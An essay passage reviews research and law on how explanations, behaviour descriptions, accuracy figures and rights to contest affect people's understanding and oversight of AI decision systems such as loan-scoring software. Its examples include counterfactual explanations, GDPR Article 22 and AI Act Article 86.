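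Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions. Participants played private lenders on a website where strangers ask for loans. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Each fact about a borrower was shaded red if it had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could also load more requests, or make up a borrower and see what the AI predicted.

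Forty people from a university mailing list did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 others did it alone online. They rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale. A 4 meant knowing which facts counted most, and a 7 meant also knowing each fact's exact effect and how the facts interacted. The table shows the average ratings.

| After participants had... | With a moderator | Online |
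|---|---|---|
| seen the AI's estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| written down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taken a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seen their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six tested forward simulation by asking participants to predict which of five ranges the AI's estimate for a borrower would fall into. The other two asked which of three borrowers the AI would rate as most or least risky. Guessing would produce about 1.9 correct answers on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

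The online group is probably closer to ordinary readers, since its members spent under four minutes on the explanations and nobody watched them. Neither writing an explanation nor taking the test changed their confidence much. It dropped only when they saw their results, to below its level before they saw any explanations. Outside an experiment, hardly anyone is tested on how well they understand a bank's software and shown the results, so the false confidence could last.

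The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for the sceptics. First, everyone saw the explanations before the test, so it can't show whether they would have predicted better or worse without them. Second, the drop in the ratings may overstate how mistaken people were. Someone who knows which facts count most deserves a 4 on the scale, but may still be unable to tell which of five ranges an estimate falls in. Participants were off by slightly more than one range on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they seem to have learned something, though less than they thought.

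Optimists can add that these explanations each covered one decision and left people to find the general pattern, which they did badly. One participant concluded that "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and thought this made no sense, having overlooked the role of other facts. A behaviour description would have stated the pattern. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) came closer to testing whether people can find a system's weaknesses. Its participants read written explanations from a system that answers questions about pictures, and in some cases the researchers had tampered with the system's input. Participants struggled to work out the system's limits, even though the researchers had chosen a simple case. But they too had to infer the limits from explanations of individual answers.

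### Knowing better and not acting on it

Stating the weakness outright may not be enough either, because people often fail to use what they know. Research on anchoring shows that people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even when they know it is irrelevant. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a mock trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million in damages. The judge instructed the jurors that these requests were not evidence. The median award was $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one.

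Cain and Don Moore tested whether a plain warning would weaken this effect. They asked 112 students factual questions, with cash prizes for accuracy, and gave each question a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. When asked for the population of the United States, then 281 million, students saw a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone trying to get them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. The rest read that the numbers were random, or that the person "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the choice of warning made no significant difference.

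This is a problem for optimists, because two of the warnings were short and specific, but the evidence is thin. Cain and Moore had not written the experiment up as a paper, and the 112 students were split among eight combinations of suggestion and warning, with about 14 in each, too few to detect a modest effect. The warnings also did not always match the suggestions, so some students saw a suggestion that was far too low and a warning that somebody wanted them to answer too high. Even an accurate warning did not give students a better number to use. Cabrera and colleagues' participants had a similar problem when they learned that the AI was probably wrong about a hotel review but not what to do about it.

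People may also ignore a warning out of politeness. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which an adviser, such as a doctor with financial ties to a drug company, admits to a conflict of interest. People trusted the advice less afterward but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could turn the advice down without the adviser knowing. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer has nobody to offend, but an applicant who hears the software's decision from a friendly loan officer may feel the same pressure.

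### When disclosure makes the advice worse

A disclosure can also affect the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) demonstrated this in an experiment with 147 students. Some students estimated how much money was in each of six jars of coins, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

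Estimators always earned more for being accurate. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the other had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. In some of the cases with a conflict, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator about it.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested an average of $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The advisers also recorded their private estimates of each jar's value and were rewarded for accuracy. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they believed, and those with a disclosed conflict over $7 more. Estimators would have had to subtract an extra $4 from the advice to be no worse off with the disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues found that people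 generally do not discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict.

The researchers give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. Advisers may feel less guilty because the other person has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. They may also raise the figure because they expect the other person to discount their advice.

According to Cain and Banker's review, other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when people receive feedback on past advice and advisers can build a reputation, or when people can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because the advice often fell outside a range that the adviser knew to be correct. They argue that real advisers' bias is mostly unintentional, and that nobody can prove otherwise. The objection is reasonable, but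 the coin experiment was unrealistic in the opposite way. Its advisers were anonymous and the researchers shuffled their reports in every round, so unlike most companies, they had no reputation to protect.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. A loan-scoring program does not feel less guilty when its output carries a warning, and it does not inflate its scores to offset readers' doubts. But the people who build and sell the program might put less effort into fixing errors once they can say that users were warned. The coin experiment makes this plausible but did not test it.

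Optimists would also say that the note in the coin experiment disclosed the wrong thing. It told estimators about the adviser's motive but not how much it affected the advice. A note saying "advice like this is about $6 too high on average" would have told them what to subtract. Human advisers might respond to such a note by adding another $6. An AI system would give the same output as before unless someone changed it, so descriptions of its errors should be more likely to stay accurate than descriptions of a human adviser's.

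### Understanding a writing assistant and missing its errors

The most direct evidence for the sceptics' claim that descriptions make people overconfident comes from the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues. Its 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants, and the researchers randomly assigned 24 to each of the two videos. One video took about four minutes to explain how to use the assistant. The other took about nine because it also covered how the assistant worked, for instance that a language model produces a set of suggestions and the system filters them before showing any.

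Each participant then had up to 20 minutes to write a letter applying for a customer service job. When they pressed the tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. They expected the people who knew how the assistant worked to supervise it better and submit letters with fewer mistakes.

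The longer video improved people's understanding. 79% of those who watched it knew that the system filtered its suggestions, compared with 21% of those who watched the shorter one. But the longer-video group's letters needed more corrections per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. Letters from the shorter-video group needed about five corrections per 300 words. If the letters varied about as much in both groups, those from the longer-video group needed about seven.

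| | Video on use only | Video on use and workings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the system answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 300 words | about 2 | about 3 |
| Rating of how easy the assistant was to use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one plausible explanation, that the longer video made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. Several details of the experiment are reasons for caution.

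In the pilot study, which had only eight participants, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who learned how the assistant worked contained a mistake, compared with 22% in the other group. The researchers used the size of this difference to decide how many people to recruit for the main experiment, which found a difference in the opposite direction.

The figures on accepted mistakes come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran to make sense of the letters and did not correct for the number of tests. The difference in the share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake could be due to chance (p = .084). The difference per word was statistically significant (p = .015), but not after the researchers adjusted for native language (p = .073). Two-thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers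 did not report a similar adjustment for the result on the finished letters, so language could explain part of that difference too.

The two videos also differed in length. People who watched the nine-minute instructional video may have been more tired or less attentive when they started writing, regardless of its content. One result fits this explanation. When asked whether it was true that the assistant "does not rely on AI", everyone who saw the shorter video answered correctly, but only 79% of those who saw the longer one did. The interviews showed that all of them knew it was an AI system, so the researchers think that some misread the question. People who misread a question might also miss a spelling mistake. A nine-minute video on an unrelated subject would have made a better comparison.

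Participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and on average both groups disagreed with the statement that its suggestions were error-free. Both groups could also tell good suggestions from bad ones to some degree. If they had picked at random, 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have contained a mistake. The actual shares imply that people with the shorter video accepted a flawed suggestion about a quarter as often as a sound one, and people with the longer video a little under half as often. Some participants may have cared more about a suggestion's content than its grammar, and when the researchers rated the letters for relevance, clarity and tone, they found no significant difference between the groups.

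The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that explaining how a system works doesn't help people catch its errors, and weaker reason to think that it does harm. Optimists can accept both conclusions, because neither video was about where the assistant failed. The researchers had instructed the language model to put a mistake in the first eight words of each flawed suggestion, so they could have written an accurate behaviour description such as "Two in five suggestions contain a mistake, usually near the beginning." Participants who knew this would have known where to look. A sceptic would answer that participants had already noticed the mistakes and still left some in their letters, so they may have lacked attention or time, which a description cannot supply. Rismani and colleagues lean towards this view, and recommend features that draw attention to the quality of each suggestion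 while people write.

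## The view that people need reasons and a way to appeal, not a model of the system

Some lawyers and designers think that an applicant who is refused a loan needs to know why the bank refused it, which facts it used, and who can change the decision, but does not need to know how the AI system behaves in general. On this view, a good notice would describe only that decision, and an applicant might win an appeal without being able to predict the system's next output.

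### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose that an explanation should help a person understand why a system reached a decision, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these requires a layperson to follow the inner workings of a system that may have millions of variables.

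They propose telling people how the facts would have had to differ to change the result, which they call a counterfactual explanation. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. The general form is: the system gave score p because certain facts had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; if those values had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and nothing else had changed, it would have given score p′.

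Wachter and colleagues want lenders to offer such statements for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part in the decision. A lender can calculate them automatically without revealing its formula. The applicant learns which record matters, which is useful because a company may hold tens of thousands of items about one person.

Suppose the bank's software takes an applicant's income, subtracts one and a half times their debts (both in thousands of pounds), and approves anyone who scores at least 30. A woman who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 15. Any of these changes would bring her up to 30:

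- an income of £45,000 and the same debts (45 − 15);
- the same income and no debts (30 − 0);
- an income of £36,000 and debts of £4,000 (36 − 6).

Each one gives a true counterfactual that she can understand without seeing the formula. Wachter and colleagues would ideally pick the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures it. Paying off the debts is the smaller change in pounds, but raising her income is smaller in percentage terms, since she would need 50% more income or 100% less debt. They therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals and considering what each person can realistically change.

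The advice can also be wrong by the time she follows it. If she changes careers to earn more, the new job might count against her, or the bank might replace the software before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a certain time.

### What a true counterfactual can leave out

Counterfactuals are more useful to people who want a different result next time than to people who want to contest this one. The bank could truthfully tell each of the three women below that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000.

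| Facts the software used | What is wrong | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Income £30,000, debts £10,000 | Nothing | Earning more or paying off debts |
| Income £30,000, debts £10,000 | She has already paid off the debts | Correcting the record |
| Income £30,000, no debts | The software deducts 15 points from women | Challenging the rule |

The first woman learns something useful. The second would score 30 if the bank had the right data, so she already qualifies. But a sentence about her income gives her no reason to check the bank's record of her debts, and she might spend years trying to earn another £15,000. The third would have got the loan if she were a man, but nothing in the sentence suggests this.

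Wachter and colleagues' definition allows for this, because a counterfactual describes what the decision depended on, whether or not it should have. In a footnote, they imagine someone who thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. It would be true that this observer would trust the person less under another star sign, but that does not make the judgement sensible.

The method works well when the mistake is in the fact that the statement mentions. In Wachter and colleagues' example of contesting a decision, someone who reads that low income led to the refusal can reply that the bank's figure is wrong or incomplete. Several counterfactuals would reveal more mistakes than one. The second woman would notice a sentence about debts she no longer had, and a sentence about her sex would give the third a strong case. But the bank has little reason to volunteer the sentence about sex.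 Its software may not even record sex, and may instead deduct points for something more common among women, such as part-time work. The applicant would then read that she would have got the loan with a full-time job, which sounds like an ordinary reason.

### A right to contest, and systems that allow for it

Someone who does find a mistake needs a person who will listen and has the power to correct it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that American proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on whole systems and on checks before anyone uses them. They argue for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the authorities must give people notice and a fair hearing before taking something important away from them. A regulator might reasonably approve loan software that is right 95% of the time, but the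 applicants in the other 5% would still need a way to get their decisions corrected. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also includes a right to contest in its recommendations on AI, and Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions.

A right to contest can be purely procedural, meaning the bank must review its decision but may reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. A review is probably enough for the woman with the outdated debt record. The woman who lost 15 points for being a woman also needs a law banning that deduction, because a reviewer who applied the bank's policy would refuse her again.

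Designers have taken up the same idea, which they call contestable AI. Alfrink (2024), in a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, treats contestability as something to design into a system, so adding a complaints address to finished software would not be enough. For the loan software, a contestable design might show applicants the figures it used, let them dispute each one, and send their objections to an employee with the authority to reverse the refusal. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale have proposed letting consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effects, an idea that Wachter and colleagues call compatible with their own. With such a tool, the woman who had paid off her debts could have entered a debt of zero and learned that she qualified.

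The bank would also have to keep the version of the software that made the decision, or calculate the counterfactuals at the time and store them. Otherwise a reviewer might test the objection on a newer version and get a different answer. All this costs money, but Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which is about government AI, argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many people, and so save money in the long run.

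### What the law requires

The main laws differ in whether companies must describe the system or the decision. In the EU, the rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and from the AI Act.

| Legal duty | What the person can find out | System or decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | That the company makes automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences | The system |
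| GDPR, Article 15 | How the company used the person's data to reach a result | The decision, and as much of the system as it takes to explain it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing directly, but the person can contest the decision | The decision |
| AI Act, transparency duties | That they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content | The system, but only that it is there |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Both |
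| US adverse-action notice | The main reasons for refusing credit | The decision |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Companies cannot easily avoid the article by splitting the work between them. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

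Article 22 does not specify what a company must do with an objection. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

1. A person decides afresh and ignores the software.
2. A person decides after considering the software's assessment, the applicant's objections or both.
3. A person checks the data and the processing, and the software decides again.
4. The software decides again with nobody involved.

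Reasons for the original decision are of little practical use in the first case, because the new decision does not depend on them. They help in the other three, where an applicant can point to a wrong figure or a bad inference. In the first two cases, the new decision is no longer fully automated, so Article 22 does not protect the applicant against it. Wachter and colleagues conclude from the wording of the GDPR that companies need not tell people about their right to contest. If they are correct, the bank could lawfully leave that right out of its letter, even though it is the most useful information the letter could give.

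They also concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation, but the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. But when she asked the agency for information, it gave her a score that showed very good credit. It added only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

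A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help determine what more the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert thought she should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers.

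The CJEU held that people can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the law. People must be able to tell which of their data the company used. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something close to this.

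An explanation like that is easier to read than the expert's list but harder to check. CK could not have verified a counterfactual any more than she could verify "equal weighting". The Court assigned the checking to someone else. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever trade secrets were at stake. These protections are substantial but slow. The dispute was over €10 a month, and the ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court had found that the agency broke the law.

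The EU AI Act's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a company or public body makes the decision using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer saw the score and then decided.

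It is less clear when people can use it. Most of the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, except those postponed by a July amendment, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. That amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change Article 86, so the article formally applies now. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment delayed the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk until 2 December 2027. An applicant who relied on the article before then would have an uncertain case. Even after that date, the Act will cover systems that were already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its old software may therefore not have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

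People also have to know that software was involved before they can ask about its role. Article 26(11) requires that they be told when a high-risk system is being used on them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists this duty among the rules with a grace period. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* describes transparency duties that have applied since August 2026, but these concern people who interact with an AI system or see content it has generated. They may not cover an applicant who only receives a letter from a loan officer.

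American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders either to state the specific reasons or to tell applicants that they can ask for them within 60 days. The notice must name the main factors the lender actually scored, such as "age of automobile", even if applicants cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

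However, the US consumer finance regulator's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes official guidance that a lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against an applicant. An American notice can therefore mention income without giving the figure that would have been high enough. This may be sufficient for someone who wants to check a record, but not for someone who wants to know how much more to earn.

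The circular's main point was that lenders cannot use an algorithm too complex for them to give accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, but this did not change the Act or Regulation B. The regulator's 2026 amendments to Regulation B matter more to people who want to contest a rule. They changed the provisions on disparate impact, which concern policies that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) calls the amendments significant. A woman who lost points for working part-time would probably find the rule harder to challenge than before, even if her notice gave the reason accurately.

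### Knowing which reason to doubt

These explanations most help applicants who can recognise a bad reason. Suppose the bank's software underestimates what self-employed people can afford because it averages their income over three years, including the year they started their business. A self-employed applicant reads in her refusal letter that the bank put her income at £30,000. She gets the same average from her tax returns and concludes that the bank is right. She understands the reason and it is true, but the decision is still a bad one. If the letter had also included the fact that the software wrongly refuses self-employed people twice as often as others, she would have had grounds to ask for a review.

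This is a serious objection to the view that people need no model of the system. Reasons help people find false data about themselves, but people need to know something about how the system errs to find a flaw in how it treats correct data. They could learn this from a behaviour description. CK knew that something was wrong only because the agency's account contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a low score with the same remark about equal weighting, she would have had no evidence of a problem.

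Defenders of the view can reply that somebody needs this knowledge, but not necessarily the applicant. A debt adviser who has seen 50 refusals from the same bank may notice how many of the clients were self-employed. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving outside auditors direct access to a system so they can request counterfactuals themselves. An auditor could take 1,000 refused applications, change only the applicant's sex or type of employment, and count how many refusals became approvals. Advocates could also bring cases for everyone affected, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of group right to contest AI systems.

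The reply is convincing as far as knowledge goes, and it makes the applicant's task much easier, since asking for help takes less understanding than identifying the flaw. But people who find the bank's letter plausible may see no reason to go to an adviser. The adviser also needs access to the system. A lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, writing in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), reported that criminal defendants regularly could not obtain information they might have used to question computer-derived evidence, because it was a trade secret. Those defendants already had a lawyer who knew what to ask for. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that claimed trade secrecy over a credit score would at least have to show the secret to a court or a data protection authority.

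## What people can learn about a system from a description and from use

People who are optimistic about short descriptions assume that a few sentences can capture the parts of a system's behaviour that matter. For example, a self-employed loan applicant would find it useful to read how often the bank's software wrongly refuses people like her, if that can be described in a sentence. If a few sentences aren't enough, people have to see the system at work. A loan officer does this every day, but a refused applicant has little chance to.

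### Predicting a feed from its posts

Popowski and colleagues tested what people can work out about an algorithm from its results alone. They showed 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. About 50 people saw each algorithm's feed. The algorithm's highest-ranked posts were at the top and some that it ranked very low were at the bottom, all with their text, date and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. Participants read nothing about the algorithm's ranking criteria. They practised guessing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher and found out whether they were right. Then they judged more pairs without feedback.

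The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

- **Available**: the concept behind the ranking comes readily to mind. The number of likes does, but the proportion of punctuation marks that are commas does not.
- **Compact**: the concept forms one idea. Likes, views and retweets can count as one idea if people already think of them together as "engagement". Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views, is not one idea to anybody.
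- **Aligned**: the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. This fails if the algorithm makes many mistakes, or if people disagree about what counts as, say, polite or funny.

People predicted 85% of rankings correctly when all three conditions held and 54%, close to guessing, when any of them failed. Even the hardest of the five algorithms that met every condition had a higher score (79.6%) than the easiest of the other 20 (61.6%). The researchers found no evidence that meeting one or two of the conditions helped.

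An algorithm's internal complexity mattered much less to how well people could predict it. One of the predictable algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate how well written each post was. A far simpler algorithm counted commas, but people who saw its ranking did little better than chance.

The scores would probably be lower on a real feed. All the posts were about politics, which made differences between them easier to notice. Each pair also contained one post the algorithm ranked very high and one it ranked very low. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the algorithms that failed were contrived, such as one that favoured posts with many odd digits in their like and view counts.

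Participants also described in their own words what they thought the algorithm was doing. Those whose description fully matched the algorithm scored 97.5%, those with a close match 90%, and those who were completely wrong 55%. Only 133 people had a close or full match, and 125 of them had been given an algorithm that met all three conditions. Participants therefore struggled mainly to find the right concept, since those who found it rarely had trouble applying it.

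Most people looked for familiar factors. Of those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought that engagement counted. When practice questions proved them wrong, more than 50 people described adding factors to their theory, usually without working out how the factors combined. One participant's final theory included views, retweets, the date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. A theory this vague is hard to use and hard to disprove. Popowski and colleagues think some people were too confident in their theories because they were hard to disprove.

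A few people predicted well for the wrong reasons. One woman always put the post with fewer words first and scored 87%, although the algorithm she was predicting used the ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got nearly everything right by giving lower ranks to posts that were 15 to 17 days old. These rules happened to work for this collection of posts, but with other posts the same people might have done no better than chance. A good score in forward simulation is therefore weaker evidence of an accurate mental model when the new cases closely resemble the old ones.

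### What a sentence could add

Nobody in this experiment received a description, so it can't show how well one would have worked. The 97.5% scored by people who found the concept themselves isn't a reliable estimate of what others would score if a sentence gave them the concept, because those people mostly had the easier algorithms and may also have been more attentive than the rest. The reasons the other algorithms were hard are a better guide to how much a sentence could help.

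| What the algorithm favours | Why people could not predict it | What a sentence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with many first-person pronouns | Hardly anyone thinks of it | Probably a lot, because readers can count "I" and "me" once they know to look |
| Ten times the ratio of second-person to first-person pronouns, plus average word length, plus the number of punctuation marks | Hardly anyone thinks of it, and it has too many parts | Little, because few readers could work it out for two posts |
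| Posts with many likes, after adding random noise to the counts | It often departs from its own rule | Something, because readers would know to look at likes, but not which posts the noise had moved |

The second algorithm fits into one sentence, so being easy to state is not enough for people to form an accurate mental model of an algorithm. Popowski and colleagues mention earlier research in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at predicting its behavior, because the true account was less compact than a rough one.

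For the loan software, a rule such as "we refuse anyone with a credit score below 600" would meet all three conditions, but weighing dozens of facts against each other would not. A bank that describes such software as considering "income, debts and other factors" leaves the applicant with the same kind of theory as the participant who listed views, retweets and the date.

Popowski and colleagues add that predicting a system's errors may take different knowledge from predicting its behaviour. Someone who believes that the loan software approves people who can afford to repay will predict most of its decisions correctly but none of its mistakes. To predict the mistakes, they would need to know what the software does when it fails at its aim. The researchers' example is a social network that ranks inappropriate posts lower. That description is good enough for someone browsing for fun, but a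 person who writes about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly which posts the network treats as inappropriate.

Behaviour descriptions like those Cabrera and colleagues tested supply some of this knowledge. The three conditions plausibly apply to them too, although no one has tested this. "Less reliable for people who are self-employed" names one familiar group, and it will help if most of the errors fall in that group. If the errors are scattered across many small groups with nothing in common, an accurate description would be long or vague.

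### Accuracy figures

A company that can't say where its system fails can still publish how often it is right. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on how people respond to such a figure. In the first, 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk read descriptions of 40 speed dates. For each date, they predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own.

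Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Each figure was true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in accuracy but made the same predictions for these 40 dates. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score for the first 20 dates and the model's, which was always 80%.

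Before this screen, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. Those who read 60% or 70% did not clearly differ from those given no figure. Before the screen, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, and afterwards it explained 1.4%. Everyone received the same advice, so a higher figure only made people more willing to accept it.

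The other two experiments varied the score that people saw halfway through. In one, 757 people read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate. Among those who then saw that it had got all of the first 20 dates right, people who had read the higher figure still followed it more. Among those who saw a score of 55%, the earlier figure no longer made a significant difference. In the other experiment, 1,042 people read a figure of 50% or 90%, then saw a score of 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone got the same advice after that. The halfway score affected how often people followed the model, whichever figure they had read. With this wider gap between the two figures, the one people had read still made a difference after a score of 55%.

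Yin and colleagues call the halfway score the model's observed accuracy, but participants only read a percentage and never found out which predictions were right. The experiments therefore compare two short descriptions, one about earlier data and one about the cases people had just worked on. The second description weakened the effect of the first. The experiments provide less evidence about what people learn from seeing a system succeed and fail.

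The screen also showed people their own accuracy. Only 68 of the 1,994 people in the first experiment had been at least as accurate as the model. After the screen, people agreed with the model more often, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. If these people had been comparing the two figures about the model, they should have agreed with it less. Yin and colleagues suggest that they compared the model with themselves. The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read "90%" and then saw 55% did not agree with the model more often, even if they had scored lower than it had.

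### Explaining accuracy with analogies

Accuracy figures may also have so little effect because people don't grasp what the percentages mean. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people who accepted or rejected ten loan applications. Participants saw twelve facts about each applicant, made a decision, saw the system's decision and could then change their own. One group saw nothing else, and a second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. Each person in the third group read the accuracy figure and was told that the system was about as reliable as one of three things: the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

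| What participants saw | Number of people | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The system's decision | 87 | 54% |
| The decision and "75% accurate" | 92 | 55% |
| The decision, "75% accurate" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system. The system got seven of the ten cases right, so everyone could have scored 70% by always agreeing with it. They would also have earned more, because each correct decision earned a £0.10 bonus. The group with analogies did significantly worse than the other two.

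He and colleagues think that the analogies reminded people that the system could be wrong, and that people who overestimated their own skill then trusted themselves instead. This is plausible, because 20 people in a pilot study got only 43% right without advice. But the researchers did not ask participants how skilled they thought they were.

People also brought their opinions of the things in the analogies to the system. One participant found weather forecasts wrong most of the time and "thought the same of the system". Another did not know how punctual French trains were. People who knew the subject of their analogy found it more useful but did not rely on the system any differently. In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies, one after another, and relied on the system about equally with each. The follow-up can't confirm that analogies lower people's accuracy, because everyone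 in it saw analogies.

Describing the system as "75% accurate" had no effect, which is consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where figures of 60% and 70% had no effect either. The notice gives readers no comparison, so they may take 75% as mediocre even though it is excellent for someone who would get 43% right alone. A notice could give both numbers: "People get about 43% of these cases right on their own, and the system gets 75%." Yin and colleagues similarly propose having people make some predictions before they use a model, so that they learn how accurate they are on their own.

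Analogies did no better at explaining an AI system's reasons. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, gave 280 laypeople an imperfect AI system for detecting skin cancer. Some of them read analogies that explained the medical concepts behind its diagnoses, in the style of comparing a telltale pattern of cells to the horn that identifies a unicorn. The analogies did not improve people's reliance on the system. Stating plainly what a concept meant for the diagnosis made people less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice.

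### When the pattern of errors changes

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. Users who learn this boundary can check the system's work only where they need to. Popowski and colleagues, citing earlier work by Gagan Bansal and others, advise designers to consider whether a more accurate model also has a less coherent error boundary. According to the research they summarise, people can do better with a system that is wrong more often if its strengths and weaknesses are consistent and easy to understand.

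An update can cause the same problem by changing which cases the system gets wrong. Suppose the bank's old software makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 applications, all of them about self-employed people. The loan officer has learned this, rechecks every self-employed applicant and corrects all the mistakes. A new version makes only 60 mistakes, all about employees who have recently moved house.
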